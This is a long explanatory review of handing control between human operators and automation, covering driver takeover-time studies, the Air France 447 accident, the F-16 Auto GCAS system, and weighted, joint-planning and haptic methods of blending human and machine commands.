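In a separate experiment that compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate. At the roadworks, a four-second buffer would require the driver to respond in just under seven seconds, which is close to the six seconds that the braking distance allowed.

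Liang and colleagues hypothesize, but have not measured, that results improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse, because a driver who hears an alarm long before any hazard is visible may take it for a false one. The decline would reflect annoyance and inefficiency more than crashes, and it may begin at different points for different people. In one experiment, elderly drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

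No single warning time is likely to suit every case, although experiments often use seven seconds and the UN built its rules for lane-keeping systems around ten. Liang and colleagues would prefer the car to estimate how long each driver will need, using cabin cameras, sensors on the wheel and pedals, and traffic data, and then add a buffer. A driver using a phone would get an earlier alarm than one watching the road. The estimate would have to be right before the takeover happened, and some of the signals it needs, such as heart rate, are still unreliable in a moving car. The car also cannot give ten seconds' notice of cones that it detects five seconds away. Longer-range sensors or warnings from other vehicles might help the driver more than a better alarm.

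### From the first touch to steady driving

How drivers use the buffer matters as much as its length. A driver who has just taken the wheel may still lack situation awareness, which is knowing what is nearby, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In two of the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed, the time people took to get physically ready to drive hardly varied between situations, possibly because the movement is largely a reflex. In an influential 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with a seven-second budget responded after 2.89 seconds on average but still had low situation awareness.

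In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) tracked drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. They used a simulator at the University of Leeds, a Jaguar cab inside a dome with a moving road scene on its walls. Forty-six experienced drivers took part, and the analysis covers 37 of them. In one drive the automation switched off after every six minutes. In another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. In both drives it stopped with no advance request, and the driver had to steer and control the speed for at least a minute before it came back on.

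Merat and colleagues divided that minute into five-second slices. For each slice, they measured how much of the time the driver was looking at the centre of the road, how much the car wandered in its lane, and how many small steering corrections the driver made.

| Time since the automation stopped | What the drivers did |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 s | Made few steering corrections, while the car stayed close to its line |
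| 10 to 15 s | Began correcting much more, while the car wandered most |
| 15 to 20 s | If they had been looking away, returned their gaze to the road, though not for good |
| 35 to 40 s | Settled into steadier steering |

The car barely moved from its line in the first ten seconds, which Merat and colleagues interpret as a delay before the drivers had really resumed control, rather than as good driving. The automation had probably left the car straight and centred on a motorway with only gentle bends, so it stayed on course until somebody had to correct it. The car then wandered, and the drivers made a burst of corrections.

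Drivers did better when the automation stopped on a schedule than when it stopped because they had looked away. Their gaze was steadier, and they made more of the small corrections that keep a car in its lane. When the automation stopped because they had looked away, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. The experiment can't show whether surprise or inattention caused the difference, because by design the drivers who were surprised had also been looking away. By the third time, around half the drivers had also learned that they could keep the automation running by pointing their head and eyes towards the road.

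Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers need around 40 seconds to regain adequate and stable control. This is about fifteen times the average takeover time in Zhang's survey, but the two numbers measure different things. The 40 seconds marks when the drivers' steering stopped changing, and it is not a safe minimum for a time budget. Merat and colleagues did not compare this steering with the same drivers' steering after a long spell of manual driving. They also gave the drivers no alarm, though one might have shortened the delay. The experiment does show that a driver can move the wheel well before driving normally. A car that kept helping with the steering during those seconds might partly compensate for the delay.

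Takeover quality is harder to measure than takeover time. Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators that researchers have used, from sideways acceleration to heart rate, with no agreement on which matter most. A popular one is how close the car came to hitting the obstacle ahead. A driver who slams on the brakes may score well on this but could be hit from behind.

### From the simulator to the road

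Only 5 of the 129 experiments in Zhang's survey used real cars. Simulators let researchers repeat the same emergency safely, but drivers who know they are in no danger may not hurry. But volunteers in a laboratory are also alert, know that someone is watching and expect something to happen, which should make them faster than a bored commuter. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of simulator accuracy. With absolute validity, the measurements match, so a takeover that lasts three seconds in the simulator would also last three seconds on the road. With relative validity, only the direction or relative size of an effect carries over. For example, if using a phone slows people down in the simulator, it also slows them down on the road, though perhaps by a different amount. Eriksson compared takeovers in a simulator with takeovers in a real automated car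 on the road and found relative validity. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times did not depend significantly on how realistic the simulator was. This is mildly reassuring, though more realistic simulators might have the same faults as less realistic ones.

The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the times themselves. There is good reason to think that holding a phone delays a takeover on a real motorway, but much less reason to think that the takeover would take 4.2 seconds.

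Takeovers recorded on real roads were faster. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with manufacturer averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's survey. But the people in these cars were probably test drivers, whose job was to watch the road and step in. Ordinary drivers reading email would probably take longer. Even test drivers can be slower, as the Uber operator's earlier three-second takeover in Tempe showed.

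### Out of the loop

A driver constantly makes small adjustments and sees their effects. Someone who only supervises an automated car stops doing this and gradually loses track of what the car is doing and why. When the automation stops, that person has to work out what is happening and respond at the same time. Human-factors engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Automation slows the responses of drivers who are supposed to be watching the road as well as those who are allowed to read. Eriksson's thesis compiles figures from several experiments on manual and assisted driving. People driving manually take about one second to respond when the car ahead brakes suddenly. When the automation failed in such a situation, drivers took 2.13 seconds to brake if the car had been controlling its own speed, and 2.48 seconds if it had also been steering. The manual figure comes from different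 studies, so the comparison is only approximate. In another experiment, more than a third of drivers failed to regain control after their adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, stopped working.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in 1983 that automation leaves people mainly to check that the machine is working and to take over when it isn't. People are poor at checking because little happens for long periods. Taking over is often harder than the work the machine was doing, since the machine tends to disengage when conditions are bad.

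Air France flight 447 shows what this can mean for professionals. The aircraft, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet on the night of 31 May 2009. France's air accident investigators set out what happened in BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Times are in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit, and two copilots remain |
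| About 02:08 | The crew turns 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid bad weather on the radar |
| 02:10:05 | The speed readings become wrong and the autopilot disconnects |
| About a minute and a half later | The captain returns, with the aircraft already in a stall |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing everyone on board |

Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. Because the measured speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a backup mode with fewer automatic protections. The copilots had no time budget because they had control from the moment the automation stopped, much like the drivers in Leeds, but they were flying at high altitude and at night.

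The crew made control inputs, which counts as taking over by the standard of the driving experiments. BEA found that these inputs were inappropriate and destabilised the aircraft's path. The crew did not connect the loss of the speed readings with the procedure for it. The copilot who was not flying noticed the deviation late, and the one who was flying did not correct it enough. The aircraft then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall, so they did not take the actions that could have ended it.

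The crew's problem was that they did not understand what the aircraft was doing, not that they were slow to take the controls. They had the authority and the physical means to fly it, and more than four minutes passed between the disconnection and the impact, several times longer than the 40 seconds the Leeds drivers' steering took to settle. The fault that disconnected the autopilot also gave the crew the same false speeds, which made it harder for them to work out what was happening. The driver at the roadworks would have a milder version of this problem, because the two sets of lane markings may confuse a person as much as they confuse the software.

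One accident is not enough to determine how much of the confusion came from supervising the autopilot instead of flying. BEA's 41 recommendations also covered pilot training, cockpit design, flight simulators and the arrangements for relieving the captain. A crew that had practised this failure at high altitude might have handled it better, even after hours of supervising an autopilot. But with only a longer warning, the copilots still would not have known what was wrong. They also had to keep the airliner flying over the Atlantic, whereas an equally confused driver can at least slow a car to a stop.

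## Switching control between machine and person

On flight 447 the autopilot disconnected at once, so the copilots had control before they understood what had happened. The car at the roadworks doesn't have to give up control so abruptly, because its software can still hold the lane for the few seconds before it reaches the cones. The designer can have the car keep steering until there is evidence that the driver has taken over.

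### Four states of a handover

In traded control the designer has to specify exactly when control changes hands. One way is to divide the handover into four states and set rules for leaving each of them. For the car, the rules could look like this:

| State | Who can start the next step | Evidence required | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine control | The car, by sounding the alarm. The driver can also take over without being asked | A known limit, a fault or enough doubt | The car misses the problem and never asks |
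| Request pending | The driver, by steering, braking or pressing a button | An input that is unlikely to be accidental | A knee knocks the wheel |
| Human input detected | The car, by switching its steering off | Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road and a sensible response | The car lets go too early |
| Human control confirmed | The driver, by switching the automation on again | A deliberate command, in conditions the car can handle | The car refuses and the driver doesn't notice |

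Simpler systems leave out the third state. Ordinary cruise control switches off as soon as the driver presses the brake. That would be risky in a car that also steers. A driver who turns to put down a cup of coffee might knock the wheel with a knee. Under the 2-degree threshold that many laboratories use, this would count as a takeover, and if the automation then switched off, nobody would be steering. In the four-state design, the automation gives way to the push but stays on. When the knee moves away, it resumes steering, with the alarm still sounding.

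The designer could instead require a firmer or longer push, but a driver swerving around a fallen cone needs the car to give way immediately. At 100 km/h, the car travels 14 metres during half a second of steady pressure. A brief nudge does little harm if the car corrects it afterwards, so it is probably safer for the car to give way at once but wait longer before switching off its automated control.

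Confirming that the driver is in control is harder than detecting an input. A camera can check where the driver is looking, and sensors can check for hands on the wheel, but neither shows that the driver has understood the road. Steady driving is poor evidence too, because the cars in the Leeds experiment drove steadily for about ten seconds before they began to wander. Steering into the open lane would be better evidence, though it may come only a second or two before the car reaches the cones.

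These rules can still fail if the driver doesn't know which state the car is in, which engineers call mode confusion. A driver might tap the brake to slow slightly, expecting the car to keep steering, while the car treats the tap as the start of a takeover. A distinct signal for every change of state helps, especially when the car stops steering. Under a guideline from Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a collaboration between government, industry and universities, a system should also pass control to the driver smoothly when a situation is beyond its range. Inagaki (2011) lists this guideline in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, along with another that the driver should be able to override the system whenever it is acting.

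### The case for final human authority

In the four-state design, the driver can take control from the car at any time, but the car can never take control from the driver. This fits the principle of human-centred automation, whose supporters argue that the person is responsible for safety and so must be in command. The machine may also have misread the situation. For example, a driver who steers across a solid line may have seen a ladder in the road that the sensors missed. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, says pilots are "adamant" about having final authority.

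A warning is consistent with this principle because the driver decides how to respond, but automatic braking is not. Regulators have also worried that drivers would stop watching the road if the car handled every emergency. Inagaki describes this worry as the reason the emergency braking systems on sale in Japan around 2011 were designed to make collisions less severe rather than to avoid them.

Inagaki thinks this concern needs closer examination. He distinguishes overtrust, which is wrongly judging a system to be trustworthy, from overreliance, which is acting on that judgement. A driver who relies on adaptive cruise control can use the time to stretch their legs or study the route. Emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, so the driver has no time to do anything useful or to step in if the brakes don't respond as expected. Inagaki therefore thinks a driver who relied on it would be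 risking their life without any benefit.

But a driver could benefit from relying on the system over a much longer period than the braking itself, for example by looking at their phone more often on every journey because the car would probably brake for them. Whether drivers do this is an empirical question that Inagaki's argument does not settle.

### When the machine takes over without being asked

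Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine must sometimes take authority on its own initiative, even in a system designed around the person. People can misjudge a situation, or they may understand it perfectly but not have time to act. Giving them full authority and then blaming them for an accident would not improve safety.

They consider two kinds of mistake by a driver. One is failing to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply. The other is doing something that the situation rules out, such as changing lanes in front of a faster car.

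In the braking case, suppose a computer monitors both the traffic and the driver. The traffic is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either acting (A) or taking no action (NA). Quotation marks show the computer's conclusion, which may be wrong. P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer recognises an unsafe situation when there is one, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it recognises an inactive driver.

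The computer checks the traffic first and checks the driver only if it classifies the traffic as unsafe. If it then classifies the driver as not braking, it sounds a warning or applies the brakes. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two checks fail independently and that the alarm and the brakes always work.

When the traffic really is unsafe and the driver really is inactive, automatic braking prevents the accident if both checks are right. Because the checks are independent, their probabilities multiply:

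P(prevented by braking) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

A warning needs both checks to be right as well, but then the driver must also respond. If IA means that the driver initiates an action, then:

P(prevented by a warning) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

A warning prevents an accident only if the driver responds, so warnings can never prevent more accidents than automatic braking does. Suppose the computer detects 95% of unsafe situations and recognises an inactive driver 98% of the time, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning. Automatic braking then prevents 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of the accidents, and a warning prevents 0.931 × 0.70 = 65.2%.

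### The cost of false alarms

The comparison so far leaves out safe traffic. The computer intervenes needlessly if it misclassifies safe traffic as unsafe and correctly detects that the driver isn't braking. The probability of this is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), whether the computer then brakes or only sounds a warning.

Suppose the computer mistakes safe traffic for unsafe 1% of the time, one situation in every 1,000 is unsafe, and no driver is braking in any of them. In 100,000 situations there are then 100 potential accidents and 99,900 chances of a false alarm, of which 99,900 × 0.01 × 0.98, or about 979, lead to one:

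| | Automatic braking | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented | 93.1 | 65.2 |
| False alarms | 979 | 979 |
| False alarms per accident prevented | 10.5 | 15.0 |

The car correctly identifies safe traffic 99% of the time, but it still brakes unnecessarily about ten times for every accident it prevents. Unsafe situations are so rare that even a 1% error rate in safe ones causes more false brakings than there are accidents to prevent. If only one situation in 10,000 were unsafe, the car would brake unnecessarily about 105 times for every accident it prevented.

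The choice therefore depends on how harmful a false braking is. A needless warning is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system, but needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. In this example, switching from warnings to automatic braking prevents another 28 accidents and turns 979 false warnings into false brakings. The switch reduces harm if fewer than about one in 35 false brakings causes a crash as bad as those prevented. At a rate of one in 100, it would cause about 10 such crashes, and at one in 20, about 49.

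The computer could make fewer mistakes by waiting until the last moment, when it has more information about the traffic. Waiting suits automatic braking, which doesn't require a person to react, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. A designer who wants the car to both warn the driver and brake automatically may need to sound the warning early, accept more false alarms, and delay the braking.

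The computer can also intervene when it fails to detect that the driver is already braking. This should be rare, because a car can easily detect pressure on its brake pedal. When it does happen, the car may brake slightly harder than the driver expects.

### Hard and soft protection

The lane-change case reverses the order of the checks. The computer first watches for signs that the driver is about to change lanes, such as more frequent glances in the side mirror, and then checks whether a faster car is coming up behind. If one is, the computer can sound a warning or resist the lane change.

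Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two ways a car can resist its driver's steering. Under hard protection, the car doesn't respond to the driver's steering for a while, and the driver can't override this. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still change lanes by applying more force, which makes it a simple form of blended control.

Hard protection prevents the accident whenever both checks are right. Soft protection works only if the driver also gives up the manoeuvre when the wheel resists, and a warning works only if the driver also does so when the alarm sounds. If both checks are right 90% of the time and 80% of drivers give up when the wheel resists, hard protection prevents 90% of the accidents and soft protection prevents 72%.

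All three methods are equally likely to activate during a safe lane change, but the consequences differ. A false warning is a nuisance, and a wrongly stiffened wheel takes extra effort to turn. Hard protection makes the driver miss a safe gap, or possibly hit whatever they were trying to steer around. Errors are also more likely here than in the braking case, because the computer has to infer what the driver is about to do instead of checking whether a pedal is pressed.

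If the driver doesn't intend to change lanes, however, a mistaken alarm is more noticeable than mistaken resistance. The driver hears the alarm, but may never feel the stiffened wheel because they aren't trying to turn it.

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator. The computer never made a mistake about the traffic or the driver. Automatic braking and hard protection against a lane change both prevented more accidents than warnings, which some drivers disregarded. Drivers readily accepted the automatic braking but did not fully accept the hard protection.

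The drivers' reluctance can't have come from seeing the computer block a safe manoeuvre, because the computer was always right. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that takes over to do what they have failed to do, but dislike one that stops them doing what they want. They propose soft protection as a compromise because it lets the driver take back authority. Inagaki reports that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even though it may prevent fewer errors.

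### A fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force has used machine-initiated authority since 2014 in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system is designed to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which usually happens when they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a tight turn. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

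Engineers had tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems, but its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the last factor in Inagaki and Sheridan's formula is zero. The warnings also had to come early enough for a conscious pilot to react, and many pilots found them so annoying that they ignored them or switched them off. Warnings have worked better elsewhere in aviation. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) credit terrain warning systems with significantly reducing this kind of accident, but think these systems have reached diminishing returns.

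Auto GCAS works from a digital map of the terrain that the pilot loads before take-off. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, describe how it decides when to act:

1. It finds the aircraft's position on the map and scans the terrain ahead, looking into the turn if the aircraft is turning.
2. It reduces this terrain to a profile of the highest points.
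3. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
4. If any part of that escape path touches the profile, it takes control and flies the escape.

Auto GCAS checks whether the aircraft can still escape, not just whether it is heading for the ground. A pilot can dive steeply at a target without triggering it if there is still room to pull up. Uber's one-second delay before braking had a similar purpose, but because its length was fixed, it could use up the time needed to avoid a collision, whereas Auto GCAS is designed to wait only while escape is still possible.

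To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that an automatic recovery would not seem premature if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could escape.

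Accounts differ on when the system acts within that period. Koltai, Ho and colleagues put activation at 1.5 seconds in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, while Burns gave a range of 0.25 to 0.8 seconds. In either case, the pilot has a chance to pull up before the system does.

### Preventing the crash comes last

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. Griffin and colleagues explain that the system therefore goes inactive if preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

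The safety system puts preventing accidents last because a false recovery could pull a fighter into another aircraft in its formation. Pilots who experienced many false recoveries would also probably switch the system off, as they did with the warnings. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version for civil aircraft, gives the example of a system that can't verify its orientation sensors. It shuts itself off because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground. As a result, the system will do nothing in some real emergencies.

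Two arrowheads on the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot, show when a takeover is coming. They move together as the danger grows and meet when the system is about to act. The pilot also hears a warning. The system returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. It also has an override function, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. A conscious pilot can also join in the recovery. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g instead of 5 and came out of the dive sooner than the aircraft would have by itself. But the software must sometimes be able to cancel the pilot's inputs, according to Griffin and colleagues. That makes sense if an unconscious pilot may be slumped against the stick, pushing it by accident.

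On 5 May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly called on him to recover. According to the student's account in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, he woke to the instructor's voice, was confused for about a second, saw the ground approaching and pulled up. Auto GCAS had already begun the recovery when he pulled up.

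The instructor couldn't tell whether the student or the machine had saved the aircraft. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the instructor found out only after the flight, from the recording of the head-up display. The confusion did no harm because the student and the machine were both pulling the nose up. At the roadworks, a car that steered left while the driver steered right would be much more dangerous.

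### The record, and what pilots think of it

According to Shapiro, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in flight tests without a failure. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in service. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no accidents of this kind in more than eight years after installation. This is stronger evidence than the number of saves because no one has to judge what would have happened without the system.

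That judgement can be difficult. The F-22 has a simpler version, in which the pilot sets a minimum altitude instead of relying on a terrain map. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents between 2016 and 2021 that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves. Lockheed Martin counts only one, from 2020, in which the software pulled a disoriented pilot's aircraft out of a dive. In the 2016 incident, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft.

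Most of the people who worked on Auto GCAS were comfortable with it acting first. Niedober and colleagues asked engineers and test pilots to choose the highest level of automation they would accept on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale. Among the engineers, 80% chose step 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the person, as did 65% of the test pilots. This is striking because the profession insists on final authority, but the respondents knew the system well and had helped to develop it. The result fits Inagaki and Sheridan's suggestion, since Auto GCAS does what the pilot has failed to do. The pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the system never acted sooner than they would have.

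Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. They also trusted it more because it recovered the aircraft with the same manoeuvre that pilots learn in training. Some people in the Air Force did not want the system. Koltai and colleagues heard that some believed the crashes it was designed to prevent "weed out the weak", and that a good pilot would never need it.

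Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots might trust the system too much. A pilot who expects it to pull up in time could fly more aggressively and use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can get. Japanese regulators had the same concern about emergency braking, and here the pilot would have something to gain from relying on the machine.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than a car. The ground doesn't move, the map is on board before take-off, and a fighter has enough thrust for one manoeuvre to work almost everywhere. Slower aircraft need at least three manoeuvres, according to the FAA VAIL Project, because they may have to turn away from a mountain they can't climb over. A related system that prevents fighters from hitting each other has nine, and the aircraft exchange data to agree on which to use. A car at roadworks has to choose between braking and steering when the people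 and vehicles around it may move unpredictably and usually can't tell it what they are about to do.

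## Blending human and machine commands

In blended control, the human and the machine deliberately act at the same time, and an arbitration rule combines their inputs into one action. When the student pilot in Arizona woke up in his diving F-16, he and the aircraft both pulled the nose up, so it hardly mattered which input counted for more. Blending could help a driver who has taken the wheel but isn't steering steadily yet, though it can go badly wrong when the two inputs conflict.

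### A weighted average

The simplest rule is linear blending, which averages the two commands:

command = a × machine command + (1 − a) × human command

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person has full control, and at 1 the machine does. If someone driving a robot with a joystick commands 1.0 m/s and the software commands 0.4 m/s because of a doorway ahead, the robot moves at 0.7 m/s when a is 0.5 and at 0.52 m/s when a is 0.8.

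The person has no override in the usual sense. With a at 0.5, they can get the 1.0 m/s they want only by asking for 1.6 m/s, if the joystick goes that far. As a approaches 1, no push is hard enough. The choice of a therefore determines how much authority the person has, and in many systems the software makes that choice again at every moment.

### Guessing what the person wants

Before the software can help, it has to infer what the person is trying to do. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) bases its method on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. The method assumes that people move fairly efficiently towards their goals, so it treats a goal as less likely the more the person's path so far looks like a detour on the way to it.

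Take a robot hand that starts 60 cm from a cup and 60 cm from a box. After the person has moved it 30 cm, it is 31 cm from the box and 45 cm from the cup. A trip to the box would then total 61 cm, a detour of 1 cm, while a trip to the cup would total 75 cm, a detour of 15 cm. In a simple version of the method, each goal scores e^(−detour), with the detour here in units of 10 cm:

box: e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

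cup: e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

If the two goals were equally likely at the start, the probability that the box is the goal is now 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.22), or about 80%. The robot plans a movement towards the box, blends it with the person's own, and can raise *a* as it becomes more confident.

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, had tested in 2012 how readily a robot should take over. Eight students used their own arm movements to guide a robot called HERB towards the farther of two objects on a table. For this experiment, the robot's confidence c depended only on distance:

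c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the object the robot was aiming for, and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. In a timid mode, the value of a increased with c but levelled off before the student lost control. In an aggressive mode, the robot took control once c passed a minimum. The robot aimed for the right object in half of the tasks. In the other half, it aimed for whichever object was closer, which at first was the wrong one.

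| | Robot aims for the right object | Robot aims for the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Easy reach | Little difference in time, and opinions were split | Timid mode faster and preferred |
| Hard reach | Aggressive mode faster for every student, and preferred | Timid mode faster and preferred |

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and the aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid one overall, largely because it did so badly when the robot was wrong. The confidence measure probably made this worse, because a hand on its way to the far object can pass close to the near one, which raises c just as the student is trying to get past. Students also said that they didn't trust the aggressive mode after seeing the robot make a mistake, and that they couldn't tell from its movement whether it was right.

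Eight students are too few to determine the value of a, but the experiment shows that a robot's confidence is a poor reason to give it authority unless the robot is more confident when it is right. Dragan and Srinivasa later concluded that the weighting should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user, and even on who the user is. A cautious designer might leave the person in full control whenever their actions fit none of the goals the robot knows.

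### Two safe paths and a collision

Averaging can fail even when both commands are good. Imagine a robot driving towards a post, which it will miss if its centre passes at least 0.2 m to either side. The person steers to pass 0.3 m to the left, and the software steers to pass 0.3 m to the right. Counting right as positive, equal weights give:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0

With equal weights, the robot drives straight into the post. If *a* is the software's weight, the robot's path is 0.6*a* − 0.3 metres from the centre of the post, so it hits the post for any *a* between about 0.17 and 0.83. Unequal weights therefore help only if they are very unequal. If a designer makes *a* rise smoothly as the software gains confidence, it will pass through that whole range.

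The roboticist Pete Trautman turned this into a general objection in 2015. Linear blending represents each side by a single command, even though the person steering left might be happy to go right, and the software may have found two good routes and dropped one. Trautman showed that a fuller probabilistic method reduces to linear blending only under restrictive assumptions. One is that the person and the software each have a single favoured course, with alternatives becoming steadily less likely on either side of it. A post in the middle of the path breaks that assumption, because there are good routes on both sides and none between them.

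His alternative is to plan over both sets of intentions jointly, looking for a path that is safe, efficient and close to what the person seems to want. In a much simplified version, the software estimates how likely the person is to intend each path, rates the path itself, and multiplies the two numbers:

| Path | Person's likely intention | Software's rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the post | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
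| Into the post | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right of the post | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The robot goes left because the person's preference for the left was much stronger than the software's slight preference for the right. The path into the post cannot be selected.

Joint planning takes more computation and needs a good model of the person. If the software wrongly estimates that the person doesn't mind which side they take, the robot may go right while they push left, and they may not know why. Linear blending with a fixed weight is at least predictable, since a harder push to the left always moves the robot further left.

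### Sharing a steering wheel

In haptic blending, a person and a motor push on the same control, so the person can feel how much of their command is getting through, which they can't with an ordinary joystick. Griffiths and Gillespie describe in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* how the person can feel what the automation is doing and go along with it or override it.

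On a steering wheel, the motor acts much like a spring that pulls the wheel toward the angle the software has chosen. If it pushes with 0.2 newton metres for each degree of disagreement, and the software chooses 5 degrees to the right while the driver holds the wheel 5 degrees to the left, the 10-degree difference produces a push of 2 newton metres. A driver who relaxes lets the wheel drift to the software's angle, and one who tenses their arms can hold it where it is, so the driver can adjust the weighting between the two commands from moment to moment. The stiffened wheel that resists an unsafe lane change works the same way, but only in an emergency.

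Designers commonly want the person to communicate continuously with the automation and keep final authority. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, argue for haptic control on these grounds. Drivers then keep final authority only if they can overpower the motor, even when they are frail or have only one hand on the wheel.

When the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel, the car can still hit the post. If they push in opposite directions with equal force, the car goes straight ahead. But the driver feels the conflict before the car has moved far, and can push harder or give way.

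Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, tested how well a driver and software could cover for each other's mistakes. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle along a winding track at 36 km/h, with ten obstacles on each run. Obstacles came into view 40 metres ahead, or about four seconds away. Two of the ten were invisible to the driver and another two to the software. The drivers knew about these gaps but not where they would come. They tried three ways of dividing control, with three runs of each:

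- With the autopilot, the software steered, and the driver took over by pressing a button.
- With active safety, the driver steered, and the software took over if it predicted a collision.
- With haptic control, both acted on the wheel throughout.

Sharing the driving between the driver and the software reduced collisions with obstacles that one of them had missed, compared with either driving alone. The autopilot did worst when the software missed the obstacle, and active safety did worst when the driver missed it, which is the case it is meant for. Haptic control gave the best results overall.

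Combining the driver's commands with the software's also led to occasional collisions with obstacles that both had detected. Bhardwaj and colleagues had tried to prevent the driver and the software from choosing opposite sides. Their software planned a new path every 0.3 seconds, starting from the current angle of the wheel, so once the driver had begun to steer left, the software would tend to plan a path to the left as well. This is a simple way to get some of the benefit of joint planning, but it works only if the driver commits to a side early enough.

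### Fading out after the alarm

Bhardwaj's drivers were alert and shared the steering, or at least watched for obstacles, throughout each 90-second run. But the driver at the roadworks is reading email when the alarm sounds. Haptic control can help only after the driver takes hold of the wheel, so the car must steer itself until then.

One approach is to weaken the motor gradually once the driver begins to steer. With the 3.3-second takeover predicted earlier for this driver, a four-second fade and no braking, the handover would go like this:

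| Time after the alarm | Motor's strength | Distance to the cones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100% | 300 m |
| 3.3 s (driver starts to steer) | 100% | 208 m |
| 5.3 s | 50% | 153 m |
| 7.3 s | 0% | 97 m |

At 5.3 seconds the driver can already outweigh the motor, but the motor still provides some help if the driver's steering is shaky. If the driver lets go then, the motor can return to full strength, much as the automation resumed steering after the wheel was knocked in the four-state design.

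*Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019) describes an experiment by Kondo and colleagues in which the motor's strength fell in a straight line like this. Drivers kept a steadier position than when the automation cut out at the moment of the alarm. But the fade had no significant advantage over automation that kept steering until the driver acted and then switched off. Much of the benefit may therefore come from not switching the automation off too early, which traded control can also do.

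Van Dintel kept the assistance on for longer. Thirty drivers in a moving simulator travelled at 100 km/h and played *Angry Birds* on a touch screen until an alarm warned of a stationary car five or seven seconds ahead in their lane. Each of the two drives had ten takeovers. In one, the automation switched off as soon as the driver steered or braked. In the other, it dropped to a weaker haptic mode that helped with the lane change and stayed on until the driver ended it.

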